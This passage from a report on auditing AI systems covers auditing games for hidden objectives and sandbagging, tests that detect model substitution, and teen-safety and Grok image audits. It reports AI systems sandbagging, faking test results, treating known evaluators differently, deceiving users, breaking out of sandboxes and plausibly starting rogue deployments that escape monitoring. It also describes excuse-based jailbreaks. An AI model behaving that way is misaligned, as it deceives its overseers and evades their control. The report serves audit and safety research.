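Researchers also study access through games in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it. Marks and colleagues ran an influential one, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, then trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access did not.

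The outcome fits what Casper and colleagues predicted, but the evidence is one failure by one team, which may have been unlucky or less skilled. The comparison also mixes white-box access with outside-the-box access, so we can't tell whether the weights or the training data made the difference. And every team knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a real company does not know.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game more realistic by including models without the planted fault. The teams came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. The fault was sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during a test. One team imitated it by training two models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. That team also supplied three models that did not sandbag, and it could give any model odd habits,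 such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to prompt the five models, read transcripts and examine activations. They identified one of the sandbagging models but missed the other, and they wrongly judged that the remaining three were sandbagging.

Given another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, the auditors judged two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing all five.

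Fine-tuning worked as Casper and colleagues had hoped, but for a different purpose. Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a better score did not prove that a model had been. Permission to fine-tune therefore seems much more useful for finding out what a model can do than for showing that it concealed its abilities. This result may not hold for models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock, and their experiment had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round.

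Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, which let them run the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama, Meta's open model, including trying to make users emotionally attached, a concern with companion apps. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to admit to it in two ways, producing 56 models. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

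With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. Its most useful additional tools were black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. The agent succeeded in 58.0 percent of attempts when the tool made the target continue raw text, 53.2 percent when it made the target write the user's next message, and 51.6 percent when it made the target continue from an opening the tool had written for it. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques gave no improvement over chat.

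White-box tools helped less, and only on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had received the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four points. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over chat.

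Part of the problem is that the agent can fail to use a clue that a tool finds. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features with readable descriptions, pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering a model's activations towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

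The successful black-box tools in *AuditBench* need more than a chat window, because they depend on control over the format of the input. Someone testing a finished companion app usually can't write the first words of its reply or strip out the conversation format. A company could grant that control without revealing any weights, and these results suggest that it is worth asking for. The experiments also used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may get more out of the same tools.

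### Planted faults and natural ones

All these games use planted faults, because otherwise nobody could check the auditors' answers. But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, which may make planted faults easier to find than faults that develop gradually in ordinary training.

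Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a bias in the other direction. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted fault.) They took 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. That training had also damaged the models in other ways. Their scores for general conversation had dropped to about 86 percent of the unmodified model's, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from that model's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by a gentler method, which undid much of the damage.

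They then tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens, which translates activations from a network's middle layers into words the model is likely to produce, recovered more of the hidden rule from the models whose general abilities had improved most. In a separate collection of 19 models, its success also rose with the model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damaged models had apparently been making the logit lens look worse than it is. A success rate from an auditing game therefore depends on how the models were built, and because the biases run in both directions, we can't simply adjust it up or down to predict an auditor's success on a commercial chatbot.

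An alternative is to study faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran several models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt, collected 30 new replies and checked whether the behaviour went away. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the program's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 replies.

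Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read activations, all of which had helped auditors find planted faults. A predictor received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor was no more accurate with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. Changing the predictor to a model from another company made no difference, nor did a night of automatic tuning. The tools usually picked up both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. In cases where the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included that link only 0.6 percent of the time.

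This is the best evidence so far against assuming that white-box tools which work on planted faults will work on real ones. However, the study tested how well the effect of an edit could be predicted, which is a different task from discovering a fault. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that alter activations, because a predictor could have used them to run something close to the real experiment, and they used fairly small models. White-box access might prove more useful for the kind of search that Marks and colleagues set, where nobody has noticed odd behaviour to explain.

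The method that did find causes needed only the ability to edit a prompt and collect more replies, and it cost about one to two dollars per investigation. In another case, the investigator found that a model had helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review because a line in its standing instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An auditor could use the same technique on a chatbot that had given dangerous advice, removing one line of the app's instructions at a time until the advice stopped. The auditor would need a copy of the instructions and permission to change them. Goyal and colleagues note that the outsiders who looked into the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could not even query the main model involved.

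### Whether the auditor tests the model that people use

An accurate test can still mislead if the model treats the auditor differently from other users. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, examined this with 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, especially safety researchers, a quarter were invented employees of the same organisations, and the rest were celebrities and ordinary Americans. The experiment placed each user's e-mail address, name and occupation in the model's context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already does this with the e-mail address. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

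On average the differences were small. With a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. It refused borderline requests just as often. But Claude treated some individuals noticeably differently. It showed suspicion of borderline requests 7.3 points less often when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more often when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI. Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models from several companies. Askell's name also lowered the stated confidence of 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

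An auditor would have trouble noticing these shifts in behaviour from a model's written reasoning. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84 percent of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5 percent. The reasoning of some older models mentioned the user much more often. In newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such mentions have almost disappeared, but the shifts in behaviour remain.

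None of the tasks involved a person in distress, so the size of the effect on a chatbot's advice is unknown. The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction as their famous colleagues, which suggests that an unknown evaluator with an address at a safety organisation or an AI company might also get slightly unrepresentative replies. Auditors can easily run part of every test from accounts that look like those of ordinary users and compare the results. Avoiding a few famous names would not be enough, because when the experiment was repeated on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, produced the largest shift, and Askell's ranked only 45th.

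The public may also be using a different model from the one that was audited. Many developers buy access to foundation models from resellers, who can make money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5 while its replies matched the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The maker of a companion app could choose a foundation model because it had passed an audit, while the app's users could be talking to a model that nobody had audited.

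How easily an auditor can detect that a provider has substituted one model for another depends on how different the two models are. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's ordinary replies from those of its quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The classifiers were about 50 percent accurate, the same as guessing. In earlier work, such classifiers had told unrelated models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. A statistical test on the text could detect the quantised version of one larger model, but it became useless when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute.

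Grey-box access helps an auditor check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are very sensitive to its weights, and Cai and colleagues found them a much stronger signal than text. But the auditor needs a copy of the true model for comparison, and the provider can stop supplying the probabilities. Differences in hardware and software also change the probabilities slightly, even when the model is the same.

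For larger swaps, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a good black-box test. They use the fact that models asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random have characteristic preferences. The auditor puts five such questions to the suspect service 50 times each, and compares the answers with a stored record of 1,000 answers per question from the genuine model. A chi-squared test for each question j gives a p-value, p_j, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if both services have the same habits. The next step combines the five:

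T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − p_j)], and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent gives great weight to any one question that clearly separates the models. If four questions show no evidence of a difference (p_j = 0.5) and the fifth gives 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005, which is strong evidence that the models differ. Averaging the five p-values would give 0.4 and hide the difference.

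Miao and colleagues tested all 240 pairings of 16 current models, with one model posing as the other. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents per audit. In this case, more queries make deeper access unnecessary. The test relies on the service treating the auditor's questions like any others, since a reseller who recognised the five questions could send just those to the genuine model. It can also raise a false alarm when someone has changed only the model's instructions or settings.

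The check also needs a trustworthy record of the genuine model, which is a problem if the suspect is the company that built it. Auditors could record the model's answers themselves while they have access, then repeat the questions after release. METR never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI deployed. A check of this kind could show an auditor in that position that something had changed, but not whether the change made the model more dangerous, or whether it came from new weights or new instructions.

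Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which weights and code produced a reply. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the hardware cut total output by less than 3 percent when many people used the service at once. It would make cheating much harder for a dishonest provider than any test on text would, but the provider has to agree to install the hardware.

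## Tests and inspections made from outside the company

Anyone can open an account with a chatbot, write to it and keep the replies. Outsiders can also collect what a model has posted in public, and they can download and examine its weights or training data if the developer has released them. None of this requires the company's agreement, so the company can't decide what an auditor asks or publishes, though it may close the auditor's account or sue.

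In most of these audits, the auditor provokes the output. If a tester poses as a distressed teenager and receives dangerous advice, the advice does not hurt a real teenager. By contrast, an auditor who finds a degrading image of a real person on a public website has found damage that would exist without the audit.

### How many questions an auditor needs

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a share p of conversations, and an auditor holds n such conversations, each independent of the others. The chance of seeing only good replies is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of at least one bad reply, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

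n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A fault that occurs once in 100 conversations therefore takes about 300 queries to find, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The same formula limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. No faults in 1,000 queries still allows a rate of up to about 0.3 percent, which in a product with 100,000 such conversations a month would be 300 bad replies.

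At five minutes a reply, one person would need 2,500 hours to read the answers to 30,000 queries, so auditors often have a second model grade them. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, it will flag about 30 good replies along with the three faulty ones. A person can easily check 33 replies, but an auditor who published the grader's count unchecked would report about eleven times the true rate.

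The queries also have to be independent. An auditor who sends the same message 1,000 times learns little about how the model responds to other messages.

Adversarial prompting, in which the auditor tries to make the model fail, needs far fewer queries because each one is more likely to produce a failure. If a chatbot gives some piece of dangerous information once in 10,000 times when asked directly, but once in 20 times when the user claims to need it for a school presentation, 60 queries with that excuse will probably produce the information at least once. But the rate of one in 20 applies only to people who use the excuse.

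Even ordinary prompts do not estimate how often a product fails in use, because the auditor chooses the mix. The overall failure rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each w is the share of real conversations of one type, and each r is the failure rate for that type. An auditor can measure the failure rates, but the shares are in the company's records. Suppose the chatbot fails 2 percent of people who say plainly that they are in danger and 20 percent of people who only hint at it. An auditor who writes 500 messages of each type will report a failure rate of 11 percent. If nine in ten real users hint, the true rate is 18.2 percent, and if one in ten does, it is 3.8 percent. The company could let the auditor correct the figure by disclosing only the mix, without handing over anyone's conversation.

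### Fixed questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest audits with a fixed set of questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had wrongly attributed opinions to a broadcaster. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

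The EBU took its questions from real searches without regard to difficulty, which counters a possible objection from companies that they were unfair. They included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The conditions were less ordinary, because each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks. The request may have produced mistakes about sources that someone who just asked the question would never see, while lifting the blocks probably improved the answers. The journalists were also judging how possible rivals treated their own employers' work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented them from favouring one assistant over another, but not from judging all of them harshly.

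The overall score also doesn't show what kind of problem each assistant had. Gemini looked much the worst, with a significant problem in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because 72 percent had bad or missing sources. But it did best on factual accuracy. By the EBU's counts, the journalists found significant inaccuracies in 14 percent of Gemini's answers and 20 percent of ChatGPT's. The assistants therefore rank differently for a reader who cares mainly about accuracy than for a broadcaster who wants proper credit.

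The 45 percent figure is also less precise than 2,709 answers would normally make it, because the answers all concern just 30 questions. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,709 answers give about as much information about news questions in general as 500 independent ones. The margin of error would rise from about 2 percentage points to more than 4, and a different choice of topics could shift the result further.

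Outdated versions are a more serious problem. By the time the EBU published in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's free default, as the EBU acknowledged. Such figures can also change quickly. In answers that BBC journalists graded, the share with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the EBU's. Yet the EBU was still campaigning with the 45 percent figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The answers were more than a year old by then, so although the figure is decent evidence about the assistants of mid-2025, it is poor evidence about their successors.

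The EBU study didn't compare assistants with other ways of looking up the news, so it can't show whether they leave people worse informed than a search engine would. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, made that comparison in August 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how they put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did. This is the marginal comparison that Casado asked for, and here it favours AI, though 30 questions about propaganda are limited evidence of how the two compare on other news.

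### Paired prompts

To test whether a model treats some people worse than others, auditors send it prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as the person's name, race or age. If the replies differ consistently, that detail is the cause. Auditors have to repeat the comparison across many cases because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions, one with no description of the patient's background and 31 with labels for characteristics such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models produced more than 1.7 million replies. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often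 as the clinical details justified. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income.

Some differences between replies may be justified, since a patient's circumstances can be medically relevant. Omar and colleagues therefore compared the replies with physicians' judgements as well as with the unlabelled version of each case, which makes their evidence of bias strong. But no doctor acted on these replies, so the study doesn't show that any patient missed a scan. An auditor looking for such a patient would need a hospital's records, including what the model advised and what the doctor then did.

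### Accounts posing as teenagers

A test of a product that gives teenagers different settings needs more than "I am 13" added to a prompt. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features for users aged 13 to 17. Parents can link their accounts to a teenager's and receive alerts about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, had already spent weeks testing ChatGPT with accounts registered to teenagers. After the launch it ran the same prompts again, for a total of more than 4,000. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

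*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm, or join in sexual role-play. It did worse at directing teenagers to help, and after the launch it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. By comparison, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says a product should detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures.

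Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that some of the institute's results got worse after the launch. For prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as needing a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of its replies before the launch and 23 percent afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The drop in hotline referrals could easily be chance if each round had 50 independent replies, but it would be hard to explain that way if each had 300.

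Fried reports that OpenAI responded that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both could be right. For example, 2,000 teenagers in crisis might write to ChatGPT one month and 1,000 see a hotline, and the next month 4,000 might write and 1,300 see one. Displays would then rise by 30 percent, while the share of teenagers who saw a hotline would fall from 50 to 32.5 percent. The institute cannot calculate from outside how often ChatGPT showed a hotline in conversations that called for a referral. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing that rate and explaining how it identified those conversations.

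Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, in conversations of up to an hour, and received no parental alerts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the findings "inaccurate", saying that linking can take several hours and that much of the testing took place before it was complete.

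Fowler responds that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests, and that alerts also failed well after the delay should have ended. The testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history. OpenAI's explanation also fits those four alerts, because the older accounts had had time to finish linking, but it doesn't fit the later failures. Testers could distinguish between the explanations by linking an account, leaving it unused for several days, and then starting a first conversation about a crisis. Whichever side is right, a parent who links an account in an emergency and expects an alert that evening would want to know about the delay.

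OpenAI has a better answer on age prediction. The company says it can recognise teenagers who register as adults. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts with hints of their age, and eventually wrote that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. According to Fried, OpenAI says that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection while they wait. The test was too short to refute the two-week claim, but it does show that a child who openly gives an age of 13 may spend a week without the full protections.

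The industry partly funds the institute, and ABC News reports that OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders. The institute says that it has complete editorial independence and that companies may comment on facts but cannot approve or edit its reports. Its verdict on ChatGPT suggests that the funding did not make it lenient in this case. A rating that was gentler than a funder's product deserved would be harder to notice.

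### When the test differs from the product

The institute's method is slow, but it avoids a problem with faster tests. Many auditors send their prompts through an API, a connection that lets software query a model directly. Torney, who runs the institute's assessments, explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that this often leaves out key parts of the product, such as its standing instructions, safety filters, memory and parental controls. An API test can therefore score a version that no teenager has used. Torney also concedes that a researcher with a test account isn't a teenager living with the product, and that a full assessment can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed.

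The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used both methods on ChatGPT in 2025. According to CommBox's *Fake friend*, CCDH's researchers first held conversations in the app as three invented 13-year-olds. They then sent prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse through the API and judged 638 of 1,200 responses (53 percent) harmful. That rate applies to the API, so it isn't the chance that a teenager gets a harmful answer in the app. The app conversations are better evidence about the product, but they covered only three personas. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming that the request was for a friend or a presentation. The tactic is fair because teenagers can think of it too, but it again measures what a persistent user can get.

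PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the chatbot also frequently shared useful information, such as a crisis hotline. OpenAI told reporters that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who express thoughts of self-harm to seek help.

CCDH also tested how a company handles complaints, which outsiders can rarely observe. It used a teenager's test account to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies. Two weeks later OpenAI had answered one, without indicating which, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. All 20 came from one account, and staff may have read reports that they did not answer. Still, by filling in a form, CCDH learned enough to raise a question that a governance auditor with access to the company's files would want to ask.

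Companies also complain that they can't check the auditor's work. When Common Sense Media rated Gemini "high risk" for young people, Google acknowledged that some replies had failed and said it had added safeguards. AI News' *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens* reports that Google also suspected the testers of using features not open to under-18s, and said it could not review the prompts. The complaint is fair because nobody can reproduce a test without its prompts. But a company that receives all the prompts can train its model to pass only those. The auditor could hand over half and keep the rest for a retest.

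Testing several products with the same prompts partly answers the complaint that the prompts are unrealistic. In late 2025, CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys who were planning violent attacks, and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the attacks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100 percent of responses and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent. Few real 13-year-olds write such messages, so these figures do not estimate how often chatbots help attackers. But they show that a chatbot can refuse, and a developer whose product fails can't easily blame the prompts when a competitor's product passed with the same ones.

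### Grok's images on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly from its X account, so auditors could sample what it had already published without prompting it themselves.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), journalists at the New York Times, had no special access to X when they reported *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used data from an analytics company to count more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between December 31 and January 8. They used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of these images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH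 took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified about 65 percent as sexualised images of men, women or children, which implies about three million such images over that period.

With random samples this large, sampling error hardly matters for the main result. For CCDH's 65 percent, it is less than one percentage point either way. The definition matters much more, because the New York Times counted only women, while CCDH included men, revealing clothing and children. Sampling error is larger for rare images. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With a count of 101, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, assuming CCDH judged every image correctly.

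AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed another 20,000 Grok images and 50,000 user requests, using Google's Gemini to judge the age of the people depicted. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2 percent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Age is difficult to judge from a picture, and if Gemini misclassified one adult in 100 as a minor, up to half of that 2 percent could be adults. The figure also can't be compared with CCDH's 101 images, because it includes all images of minors, while CCDH counted only sexualised ones.

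These images are much closer to demonstrated harm than anything a tester provokes, but counting them does not show how many people were victims. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some images may show invented people, and some users may have edited photographs of themselves. In individual cases, the proof of harm was sometimes public. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who found a sexualised image of herself on X, demanded its deletion and wrote that she had not given permission. Her post identifies the victim and the lack of consent, and the image shows what Grok did. Her case proves that at least some of the images injured someone, while the figure in the millions is an estimate of scale.

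X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times. On January 8, X restricted Grok's image-making to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images, and it later said it would block requests to Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15. The new limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private, and samples from X can't include those images.

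To find out whether the new limits on Grok worked, reporters had to go back to prompting it. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok prompts warning that the person in the picture did not consent. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical prompts.

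The fall from 82 to 67 percent is weak evidence of progress, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The test showed that the problem had not been solved, but it could not measure how many people were still making such images. xAI did not help to answer that question. According to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*, the company repeatedly answered questions with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies".

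Auditors could count Grok's images only because Grok posted them publicly. If a companion app gave dangerous advice to the same number of people in private, outsiders would have nothing to sample. Even public data can be hard to collect. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, says X blocked its research into sexualised images.

### Released weights and the LAION-5B dataset

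When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has white-box access, so an auditor can retrain the model without asking the developer, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Llama. But the downloaded weights don't include the filters and instructions of any product that uses them, or any record of what users did.

Released training data can contain direct proof of harm. In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of links to about 5.85 billion images on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit of the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

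Viewing or keeping such images is a crime, so Thiel needed a method that did not involve looking at them. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Use the scores that LAION had attached to its entries, which estimate how likely each image is to be unsafe, to select the most suspicious links.
2. Send those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
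3. Search the dataset for images similar to the matches.
4. Have the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully handle the material, verify the results.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. By the 3/p rule, someone opening links at random would have needed to check about 17 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Thiel could find them because the whole dataset was open and its labels indicated which entries to check. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working by 2023 and fingerprint matching detects only images already known to the authorities.

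The confirmed images are records of crimes against real children, and the dataset linked to copies that were still online. Of the audits described here that were done without the company's help, this one comes closest to proving harm. A developer who downloaded every image in LAION-5B would almost certainly have downloaded illegal ones, but the audit didn't establish what any particular model learned from them or that a model's output had injured someone.

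LAION withdrew the dataset when the findings came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset against lists from child protection organisations and removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's audit. The same month, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version trained on LAION data, from a popular model-sharing site and called this a planned retirement. Neither step affected copies of the dataset and the model that people had already downloaded.

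OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the training data of their main models, so an outsider who suspects that the data contains similar material can't run Thiel's check without their consent.

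## Assessments made inside AI companies

An AI company usually uses its strongest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders can test them during that time only with the company's consent. Assessors who have that consent can use the unreleased models, read private records and question staff. They may also see a model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, which companies often hide from customers. However, the company chooses its assessors and usually keeps some control over what they publish.

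Most outside testers have had much less than this. Until recently they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could begin acting on its own inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model alone can't cover. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the break-in at Hugging Face supports the conclusion. OpenAI's models carried out that attack during safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes.

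### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which non-public facts could be published, METR wrote the public report, which the companies could not veto. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

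METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of how they used agents.

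According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the evidence on motive consisted largely of incidents, and the report documents 44 of them. METR graded them on two scales, one for overreach, such as breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or using unauthorized resources, and one for deceptiveness, such as lying to a user or erasing evidence. Agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, which seems wise given the doubts about planted faults.

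To assess opportunity, METR used information about the models' architecture. None of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of step-by-step reasoning without writing it down, so an agent that needed such reasoning to plan a rogue deployment would leave text that someone could read. METR also found that systems for monitoring agents had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors found weaknesses in them.

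METR concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. These limits apply only to the models of that period, since METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

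Some of METR's evidence was available without special access. METR took part of its incident list from system cards, which companies publish about new models, and an outsider could have caught released models cheating on tests. But outsiders could not have learned what the unreleased models could do, what their raw reasoning contained, which incidents companies had reported privately, or that the models needed to write down long reasoning. Access mattered most for setting an upper limit on the risk, because an assessor needs to know where the company runs agents and who is watching them to argue that agents could not hide a large deployment. METR says its access let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

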